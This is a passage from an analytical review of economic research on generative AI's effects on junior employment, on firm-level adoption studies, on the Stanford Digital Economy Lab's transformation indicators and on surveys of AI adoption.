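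Economists at the Federal Reserve Board take a similarly cautious view of the overall evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of existing research, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the labor market effects so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They see evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. The staff paper dates from November but is based mostly on analysis completed in June, and it does not represent the Board's official position.

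Smith (2026) takes a firmer view in the September Dallas Fed article *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, arguing that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can complete more efficiently than people can. The two assessments are compatible, because a drop in demand for some entry-level workers can be too small to show up in national totals.

### The remaining disagreements

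The employment gap in the ADP data is six times the gap in the ACS, even though both figures cover the same age group, exposure quintiles and years. Adjusting for the kinds of workers covered, the sector mix and the census weights narrows the difference but doesn't eliminate it. The largest unexplained part comes from young workers in the least exposed jobs, whose employment grew strongly at ADP's clients but was nearly flat in the ACS.

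Comparisons for later years could show whether the discrepancy persists. The payroll gap had reached about −0.205 by mid-2026. If the national gap has also widened, the ADP sample may have exaggerated a real trend, but if it is still near zero, the divergence outside office industries may be largely specific to ADP's clients.

Kaymak's results also conflict with those of Eckhardt and Goldschlag on whether unemployment has risen more or less in exposed occupations. Both studies use the CPS, so the choice of survey cannot explain the difference. The newer study covers a later period, when prospects may have worsened, but differences in method could also contribute.

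The estimates also differ on timing. Tucker's basic estimates show hiring dropping immediately after ChatGPT's release, while the adjusted ones suggest that some of the change began with the pandemic. The February 2026 estimates from inside ADP's client firms become statistically significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data for testing how far their results apply nationally would be frequent records of all employment, with each worker's age and occupation.

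## Studies that compare firms by their use of AI

Payroll records and national surveys can show young people in AI-exposed occupations falling behind, but not whether their employers use AI. Suppose two accounting firms have identical staff, but one gives every employee a chatbot and the other bans chatbots. Comparing such firms gives better evidence of whether AI is the cause, because many other possible causes, such as disrupted schooling and high interest rates, apply to young accountants at both.

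Comparisons between occupations lack this advantage. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that junior job postings in occupations exposed to AI fell much more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had opened in 2021 and 2022, its trend did not change at the release, and exposure to remote work could explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons between firms a promising way to identify AI's effects. They cannot make these comparisons themselves because ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous, but other researchers have done so with different employment data. Those researchers' results range from a clear fall in junior employment at firms that adopted AI to a clear rise.

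Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, a simpler version of the triple difference in Tucker's Census Bureau study:

estimated effect = change at adopting firms − change at other firms

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't removes the effect of anything that changes junior employment equally at both. Researchers can check whether junior employment was changing in the same way in the two groups before adoption, but not whether it would have continued to do so without AI.

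### Fewer juniors at firms that recruit AI specialists

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) is based on LinkedIn résumés and job postings collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The May 2026 revision covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. They found these jobs by searching the postings for keywords and then using a language model to discard those that only mentioned AI in passing.

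By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this definition. They made up 3.7 percent of firms but about 16 percent of employment, so the average adopter was more than four times the size of the average firm.

Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm to control for shocks to the whole firm, and the estimate was again about 9 percent.

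Two further results make AI a more plausible cause. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 percent more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. As in the ADP data, the decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring, and fewer juniors left their firms than before.

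The timing is less convincing, because the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, again too early for AI to have replaced much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and add that the decline could be temporary if those expectations were too high. They also tracked firms relative to the date of their first integrator posting. Adopters did not differ significantly from other firms in the eight quarters before that date, but their junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. This is better evidence than the drop in early 2023, because firms posted at different times and a single economic shock would not line up with each firm's posting date.

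Hosseini and Lichtinger released the first version on 31 August 2025, five days after the Canaries paper. The October 2025 version covered 62 million workers and reported the same main finding. In the 2026 revision, they focus more on why AI would affect juniors in particular, and test their theory against the tasks listed in job postings.

### No difference between Danish employers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reached a different result in Denmark. Working with the national statistics office, they surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of each person's hours, earnings and occupation through December 2024. Their late 2024 survey has about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They count a workplace as an adopter if its workers say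 their employer encourages them to use AI chatbots. About 43 percent of employers encouraged their use.

Early-career employment has declined in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark too, including software development, customer support and marketing. But the early-career share of employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard use this limit to calculate the most that adoption could have contributed to the national decline:

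0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent. Employers' adoption of AI could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline. The limit of a third of a percentage point is about 4 percent of early-career employment, less than half the decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American firms that adopted AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even where employers encouraged staff to use AI, trained them and provided a company chatbot. They conclude that employers have so far responded by rearranging work, for example by having staff review AI output, rather than by changing how many people they employ.

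The comparison group also used AI, which weakens the study. At workplaces with no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where the employer encouraged use but provided no training or chatbot, 76 percent had tried them and 18 percent used them daily. The study therefore compares workplaces with more and less AI use, and the difference in daily use might be too small to have a detectable effect on hiring. The records also stop at the end of 2024, so they do not cover the period when the American payroll gap grew to its present size.

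Humlum and Vestergaard released an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), three months before the Canaries paper. They used the same surveys and also found minimal economic effects. In the 2026 version, they respond to the Canaries paper by testing whether adoption explains the early-career decline, and they put more emphasis on how work has changed inside firms.

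### More juniors at firms that spend heavily on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) measured adoption by companies' spending on AI. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments, supplied spending records for 21,559 US firms, and Revelio Labs supplied the firms' employment histories. A firm becomes an adopter when it starts spending at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers classed the third of adopters that spent the most per employee as high-intensity and the rest as low-intensity.

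They compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted AI later, using only the months before those firms adopted it. They leave out firms that never buy AI because those firms were already growing much more slowly than adopters.

| Outcome over the two years after adoption | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | −0.6% | +10.2%\* |
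| Entry-level headcount | −1.7% | +12.0%\* |
| Entry-level share of staff, in percentage points | −0.52\* | +1.15\* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level, as is the figure of −0.52.

The high-intensity firms, whose growth Kharazian and colleagues emphasize, averaged about 27 employees just before adoption, compared with 193 at low-intensity firms. Multiplying these averages by the number of firms in each group shows that high-intensity firms employed about 5 percent of the people at adopting firms. At the low-intensity firms, which employed the other 95 percent, headcount did not change significantly and the share of entry-level workers fell slightly.

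It is also doubtful that AI caused the growth. The estimated gain in headcount at high-intensity firms reaches about 57 percent after two years, although this estimate is imprecise. In the first three months after adoption, these firms spent an average of $34 per employee a month on AI, or roughly $900 a month for a firm of 27 people. Spending may have risen later, but a simpler explanation is that young companies buy software and hire staff at the same time, for example after raising money from investors. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, headcount at high-intensity firms already differed significantly from headcount in the comparison group. When the researchers split the sample by sector, they found a significant gain only in information, which includes software and internet companies.

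Two of the three authors work for Ramp and the third for Revelio Labs. They advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. Their results support this only weakly, because the firms that hired more may have been growing for other reasons.

The study does not cover freelancers, whom a firm can stop using without changing its headcount. An earlier study of Ramp's data, *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), examined firms' spending on online freelance marketplaces. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers later adopted AI more intensively, and for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. AI could therefore replace some workers who are not on a firm's payroll.

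### Why the results differ

The two American studies use employment data from the same supplier, so their opposite results probably come from differences in which firms they study and how they define adoption. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study tend to be large companies, many of which probably recruit graduates regularly and can hire fewer of them. The high-intensity adopters in Ramp's study are small firms, many of them in technology.

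The choice of comparison group does not explain the disagreement. When Kharazian and colleagues compared high-intensity adopters with firms that never adopted, as Hosseini and Lichtinger do, entry-level headcount still rose by about 11.5 percent. Both studies may be right about the firms they cover, and AI adoption may go with junior hiring at some companies and cuts at others.

The Danish study is harder to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to build AI into the business, so it may have less effect on hiring. The two countries' economies also differ. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports both findings in its research note without choosing between them.

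### States and regions as a substitute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot identify which firms use AI, so they compare states by their use of Claude, based on the February 2026 release of Anthropic's data. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest use.

This is the pattern we would expect if AI were reducing junior hiring, but it gives little information about which employers cut back. Suppose a state has one company that uses Claude heavily and keeps hiring graduates, and another that uses no AI and stops hiring them. The state would have high AI use and falling junior employment, even though the two occurred at different firms. The usage data also come too late to show that heavy AI use preceded the fall in junior employment.

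For the four Census regions, the table shows how much early-career employment fell in the most exposed quintile and the gap in employment growth between that quintile and the least exposed one.

| Region | Change in most exposed quintile | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −25.6 | 4.2 |
| Northeast | −13% | −25.4 | 5.4 |
| Midwest | −9% | −13.9 | 5.3 |
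| South | −7% | −15.7 | 4.7 |

Exposed young workers did much worse in the West than in the Northeast, but the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is almost the same in both regions. This implies that the least exposed occupations grew faster in the Northeast. The gap is statistically significant in every region, so a local slump, such as one in California's technology industry, is unlikely to have produced the national result.

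The differences between regions are less certain. The largest, between the West and the Midwest, is 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 6.8 if the two estimates are independent, so it could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it could reflect the West's larger technology industry rather than AI.

### Problems with comparing adopters

Citing a 2026 paper by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with firm-level data: firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms may act in anticipation, and AI can affect firms that do not use it.

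Firms that adopt AI can differ greatly from other firms. In the Ramp data, the typical adopter grew by 6.0 percent in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted, and 34 percent of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5 percent of the other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same problem among individual workers. Those who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were more comparable to those that did not, since characteristics such as size, age and productivity explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Similar trends before adoption also make a comparison more credible, but they cannot rule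 out that a new strategy or a change of management led a firm to both adopt AI and cut junior hiring.

Every available measure of adoption also misclassifies some firms. A company can use AI widely without advertising for a specialist, and a company of 1,000 people counts as an adopter in the Ramp data if it spends $100 a month. Such errors usually make the estimated effect smaller than the true one. If AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent at every firm that used it, but a third of the firms classified as non-adopters also used it, junior employment in that comparison group would fall by 3 percent, and the estimated effect would be a decline of 6 percentage points instead of 9.

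If all employers stop hiring junior staff because they expect AI to do the work, adopters and non-adopters will look the same, and comparing them will show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this and mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause of the Danish decline. In the Ramp study, anticipation could even make a negative effect look positive. If firms cut junior hiring a few months before they start paying for AI, the future adopters in the comparison group will be shrinking, and firms that have already adopted will seem to grow by comparison.

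Finally, adopters can affect their competitors. Suppose two law firms each employ 100 junior staff. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 105, while the other shrinks to 85. Comparing the two firms gives an estimated effect of +20 percentage points, but total junior employment has fallen from 200 to 190. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, because a comparison between firms leaves out any change that the firms share or pass on to each other.

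Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small in Denmark. In their model, firms that adopt AI affect competitors only if the adopters' own employment or wages change, and neither changed. The 11 exposed occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings also held steady at 20 percent. These findings answer the concern about lost clients well, but they do not address anticipation, because a firm can change its hiring based on expectations even if its competitors have done nothing.

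### What a convincing design would need

A better study would combine payroll records that include age and occupation with monthly data on how much each employer uses AI. Spending records could supply part of the data on AI use. In *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter about its study, Ramp notes that a Stanford paper had recommended business spending data for this purpose. Researchers would also need to know how employees use the tools, because employees can use the same subscription to automate tasks or to complement their own work.

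Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and better data would not solve this problem. Researchers need a factor that leads some firms to adopt earlier than others but is otherwise unrelated to their hiring. Kharazian and colleagues describe how Hampole and co-authors tried this by using firms' historical links to universities to predict their exposure to AI. But the universities a firm recruits from could also affect its junior hiring directly.

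An experiment would be more reliable. Humlum and Vestergaard cite one in which researchers randomly offered workers Microsoft's Copilot assistant. This design can show how the tool changes individuals' work, but not how it affects hiring, because managers make hiring decisions for a whole team or firm. An experiment on hiring would require a software supplier to give access to randomly chosen companies or branches first and to the others later. The share of companies with early access would also have to vary across local markets, so that researchers could check whether junior employment also changed at companies still waiting for access.

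Such an experiment would be difficult now that most firms can buy AI, and it could not measure what happened in 2023. Researchers would also need to ask managers what they expect AI to do, since those still waiting for access might already be holding back on hiring.

A smaller improvement may be possible for the ADP data. ADP knows which companies its records belong to, so it could match the companies to a measure of their AI use and give the Stanford researchers the matched data without the names. It would have to group the companies broadly enough that nobody could identify a large employer from its industry, size and AI use.

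## Economy-wide statistics as signs of AI-driven transformation

National totals include effects of AI that all firms share, which comparisons between firms miss, but they also reflect everything else that moves the economy. The Transformation Tracker uses these totals to look for signs of a transformation, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines as a technology-driven change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster.

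### How capital could drive growth on its own

In the tracker's scenario, machines and software replace labor so well that output no longer depends on the number of workers. Firms could then reinvest the income from their machines in more machines, and the economy would keep growing with the same workforce or a smaller one. Today this process is limited because most machines still require workers.

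How soon it runs into those limits depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when capital becomes cheaper:

σ = percentage rise in capital per worker ÷ percentage fall in the cost of capital relative to labor

The scenario requires σ to be greater than 1. Suppose capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labor. If σ is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 percent more capital per worker, so their spending on capital rises about 2.5 percent relative to spending on labor. If σ is 0.5, they use only 5 percent more capital per worker, and their relative spending on it falls about 5 percent. As capital keeps getting cheaper, its share of income approaches 100 percent if σ is 1.25 and zero if σ is 0.5.

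Nordhaus (2015) worked out what this means for growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the working paper behind his 2021 article. In simplified form, his equation is:

output growth = α × (growth in capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth in labor

Here, α is capital's share of income. Suppose the workforce is constant, the amount of capital grows by 3 percent a year, and its quality improves by 10 percent a year. Output grows by 2.6 percent a year if α is 0.2, and by 10.4 percent if α is 0.8. Faster growth also leaves more output to invest, which raises growth further.

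If σ is above 1, capital's share of income should rise, productivity growth should speed up, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock because it improves fastest.

The process can take decades to become visible. When Nordhaus simulated it with a σ of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10 percent a year, growth became explosive only after about 70 years. Wages soared, even though labor's share of income shrank to almost nothing. The wage increase depends on the assumption that all workers are alike. If unskilled workers were perfect substitutes for computers, their wages would fall along with the price of computers.

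The main objection to the scenario is that σ seems to be too low. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, Albrecht notes that most estimates are well below 1. But those estimates describe past technology, and AI might replace labor more easily than earlier machines did. The tracker omits σ because the lab considers timely, consistent estimates too difficult to maintain.

### Nordhaus's own tests

Nordhaus applied seven tests to US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014, and five came out negative. Productivity and wages were not accelerating, the prices of capital goods were not falling faster, and the ratio of capital to output was not rising rapidly. Consumers were not shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. The two positive results were a rising capital share and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock.

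He then extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, economic growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. At the pace since 2000, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share would take more than a century to reach the same level.

The lab took three of its indicators from the six in Nordhaus's 2021 article: productivity growth, the capital share and the information share of capital. It left out σ, the hard-to-measure productivity gains that standard accounts miss, and the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise, but the lab argues that it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more.

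None of the 12 indicators covers consumer demand. This omission is significant because Nordhaus showed that even very rapid progress in computing has little effect on overall growth if people spend most of their money on things that computing doesn't make cheaper.

### The 12 indicators

The lab grades each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of transformation. The table shows the grades from the update of 1 July 2026. The lab names a data source for only four of the indicators in its descriptions. It cites Treasury yields for the interest rate and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) for the three measures of the capital stock.

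| Indicator | What it measures | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Growth in total output | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Output growth that added labor and capital do not explain | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Growth in output per hour of labor | Neutral |
| Real interest rate | Yield on 10-year inflation-protected Treasury securities | Mild |
| Capital share | Capital's share of income | Strong |
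| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Capital's share of spending on electronics, including the whole supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | The same measure for whichever industry has the highest share | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment | Share of private nonresidential equipment (BEA) | Mild |
| Software | Share of the combined stock of software and research and development (BEA) | Mild |
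| Software and research and development | Share of private nonresidential fixed assets (BEA) | Strong |
| Primary energy consumption | Growth in energy use | Neutral |
| Electricity generation | Growth in electricity generated | Mild |

In May, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. By July, only the real interest rate indicator had changed, from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

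The network-adjusted capital share measures how much of a product's price goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a server sells for $1,000. Its manufacturer pays $300 in wages, keeps $300 as a return on capital, and spends $400 on parts. If the parts supplier splits its $400 equally between wages and capital, capital receives $500 of the $1,000, or 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid labor at any stage. This measure reflects that scenario more directly than the ordinary capital share does, and neither version of it is rising.

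Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to become much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A higher return on capital would also push rates up. But according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* (2026), investment in data centers is pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. The July change to "mild" is therefore compatible with an ordinary investment boom.

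The energy indicators could also miss explosive growth, which the lab expects to require much more energy. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for a given computation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since the first electronic computers. If efficiency kept improving that fast, output could grow rapidly without a matching rise in energy use.

### How the lab assigns the grades

The lab first puts the indicators on comparable scales. A growth rate has no upper limit, but a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the lab converts each share *s* to its logit, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which has no limit either. It then takes these steps:

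1. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and models how long departures from the trend tend to last.
2. It simulates many alternative histories from this model and fits the trend again to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010 and the indicator had only fluctuated around its 2010 level since then.
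4. It compares the actual one-year average with the simulated ones. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

These cutoffs are generous enough that each indicator would have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong grade even if nothing had changed since 2010. An average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would therefore receive one by chance. The July count of six is well above that, and no indicator was graded contradictory, although chance would also produce an average of 2.4 of those. But the indicators are not independent. Three of the six positive grades come from the makeup of the capital stock, so a single investment boom could produce all three.

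Step 3 matters most for interpreting the grades. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since the 1990s and was 36 percent in 2010. If that trend simply continued, the share would be 40.8 percent by 2026. The lab compares it with the flat 2010 level, so it would be 4.8 points above the baseline. If the share normally fluctuates by only a point or two, the lab would call this strong evidence.

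The lab chose this rule deliberately, both to count a trend's persistence as evidence and to require a declining indicator to recover to a higher level before receiving a positive grade. Counting persistence makes sense if transformation is a gradual process that began with earlier computers. But the rule makes the grades a poor guide to whether generative AI has changed anything. The lab could address this by also grading each indicator against a continuation of its trend, which would show whether the rise had sped up.

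### Capital share: strong evidence

The lab grades the capital share as strong because its long rise has continued, not because the rise has accelerated. Nordhaus had already found that the share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1990, and by nearly 0.5 points a year from 2000, in data that ended almost a decade before ChatGPT's release.

He also warned against reading too much into the rise in capital's share of income. His measure counts all income other than labor compensation as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly pay for their work. He cites research suggesting that much of the rise could come from housing or measurement errors. Higher profit margins would also raise the share, even if no machines replaced workers.

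If the low estimates of σ are right, cheaper capital should reduce capital's share of income, so the rise in that share must have another cause. The rise could be an early sign of the scenario only if those estimates are wrong. The capital share alone cannot show whether they are, so calling it "strong evidence" is misleading.

### Total factor productivity: neutral evidence

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after accounting for additional labor and capital:

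TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labor growth

If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labor by 1 percent, and capital's share is 0.4, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8 percent. Labor productivity grows faster, by about 2 percent, because each worker also has more capital. A company that builds data centers can therefore raise labor productivity without raising TFP.

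This makes TFP a better test of whether AI is helping the economy produce more from the same resources. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades TFP neutral because it sees no break from recent levels. In Nordhaus's model, TFP growth should rise along with the capital share, so a strong grade for the capital share and a neutral grade for TFP do not fit the scenario.

The neutral grade does not rule out a later acceleration. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on training and reorganization. Standard statistics count most of that effort as a cost but do not count the resulting know-how as an investment, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

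### Information-processing equipment: mild evidence

Information-processing equipment, which includes computers and communications equipment, fell as a share of private nonresidential equipment from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to the levels of the early 2000s. The recovery fits the scenario's prediction about the mix of capital goods, but it began years before generative AI, and the share is still far from approaching 100 percent.

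The choice of denominator also affects the result. In Nordhaus's figures, this equipment fell from 4.5 percent of all private fixed assets in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012. The lab measures it as a share of nonresidential equipment, and in the same figures that share was about 24 percent in both years.

Price changes also complicate the equipment share because the lab uses BEA's current-cost figures, which value old and new equipment at today's prices. Carollo and colleagues report that the data-center boom has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Higher chip prices could increase the equipment share even if firms had no more computing power than before.

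More fundamentally, the indicator tracks what firms buy without measuring what they gain from it. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) make a similar distinction in a July guide to the data worth watching, asking whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or are starting to appear in employment and productivity. They see only limited signs of a broad transformation in those two areas.

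### Late and revised data

The lab updates the tracker monthly, but many of the statistics behind it change less often. BEA publishes its detailed capital-stock estimates once a year, so those three grades can stay the same for months because there are no new data. Treasury yields change daily, and the interest rate was the only indicator whose grade changed between May and July. The one-year averages make the grades less erratic but delay them further.

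Government agencies also revise their figures, sometimes substantially. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Such a revision raises measured output per worker even though output has not increased.

### Did productivity take off in 2025?

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that that revision was a sign that AI was finally raising productivity (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Employers had added very few workers, but the economy had kept growing, and fourth-quarter output was on track to rise at an annual rate of 3.7 percent. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He concluded that the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest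 phase".

The jobs revision removed 403,000 of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, or about 0.25 percent, so it adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Most of the 1.3-point increase over the previous average must have other causes.

The output figures soon looked weaker as well. Official data released on 20 February showed growth of 2.2 percent for 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted in The Nightly. Jobs grew by only about 0.1 percent, so output per job rose by roughly 2.1 percent. This isn't directly comparable with Brynjolfsson's estimate, since official productivity statistics use hours worked and usually cover only businesses, but it suggests a smaller acceleration.

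The timing is a bigger problem for his argument. The Labor Department had already reported productivity growth of 2.7 percent for 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). On these figures, growth was no faster in 2025 than the year before, when fewer companies were using AI. Carollo and colleagues similarly find in their Federal Reserve staff paper that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

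The two sides disagree less about the future. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may increase over the next several years as firms learn to use it. Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. He also has a public $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade.

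Brynjolfsson's own tracker rates labor productivity growth as neutral. His assessment in the article differs because he compared 2025 with the 2010s, a weak decade, while the lab's model uses data from 1997 to 2019, which include the productivity boom around the turn of the century. A rate of 2.7 percent is high compared with the 2010s but unremarkable compared with that boom.

### Evidence from individual industries

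If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Kansas City Fed study (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), finds that productivity did grow faster in industries with higher AI adoption. However, a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022, and adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution to the total. Syverson (2026) also found a positive relationship between AI adoption and productivity gains across sectors, but it may have been due to chance.

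The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, is the most likely to show an effect from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares this sector with the whole economy.

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Annual average, 2010–2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
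| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. An acceleration of 6 percentage points there adds about 0.4 points to overall productivity growth. The sector could therefore explain nearly half of the national pickup from 1.22 to 2.17 percent.

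It is less clear that AI made the sector's workers more productive. The sector includes data centers, which have a lot of expensive equipment but few employees. When a company opens one, output per worker rises because there is more capital, even if AI does not help the staff. This would be an effect of spending on AI, but not yet the kind of efficiency gain Brynjolfsson describes.

Official statistics cannot easily separate the two because the US national accounts have no line item for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, therefore estimated its effects indirectly. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. It is also associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers, which is hard to reconcile with the payroll data on young people in exposed occupations.

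## Surveys of AI adoption by workers and firms

To test whether AI raises productivity in the industries that use it most, researchers need a reliable measure of who uses it. Published estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 percent, depending on whom researchers surveyed and what they counted. The Adoption Monitor collects several of these surveys on one page.

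### The component surveys

Four of the monitor's five sources cover individuals in the United States. One of them, the Real-Time Population Survey, has included questions on generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report that the share of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3 percent in August 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), also includes use outside work and people without jobs, and its latest figure is 61.8 percent.

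Gallup asks employees about AI in general and counts anyone who uses it at work at least a few times a year. Its samples are much larger than those of the Real-Time Population Survey, with 23,717 employees in February 2026 compared with about 5,000 adults per round. The other two sources that survey individuals are a Pew Research Center survey on ChatGPT and a series of worker surveys by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues.

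For firms, the monitor relies on *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks and an Australian university to survey senior executives, who selected the kinds of AI their firm was using from a list of seven. The table also includes the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is not part of the monitor.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest figure |
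|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18–64 | Using generative AI "for your job", or for any purpose | 45.2% of workers and 61.8% of adults, second quarter of 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 52%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever having used ChatGPT | 34%, published June 2025 |
| Hartley and colleagues | US workers | Using generative AI at work | 33% of users use it daily, December 2025 |
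| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm uses at least one of seven kinds of AI | 69% of firms, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Census Bureau | US businesses | The firm uses AI in any business function | 18% of firms, December 2025 |

The Gallup figure comes from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since added a May–July 2026 round of the executive survey, which also covers Canada, Mexico and South Africa.

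The Real-Time Population Survey uses an online panel whose members receive a small payment, so its sample is not random, and those members may be more comfortable with technology than the average worker. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, address this by setting targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighting the answers to match the official household survey. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to the estimate from a survey that selected households at random by address and included people without internet access.

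None of these series covers the first months after ChatGPT's release. The Census Bureau added its AI questions in September 2023, and the first worker figure above dates from almost a year later. The surveys therefore cannot show how many employers of young workers were using AI when the payroll gap began.

### Different thresholds for workers

In *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp reports that 45 percent of workers surveyed by Gallup in August 2025 used AI at work at least a few times a year. In the Real-Time Population Survey that same month, Bick and colleagues found that 37.4 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Gallup's lower threshold and broader definition of AI probably explain much of the difference, which was still about 7 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026.

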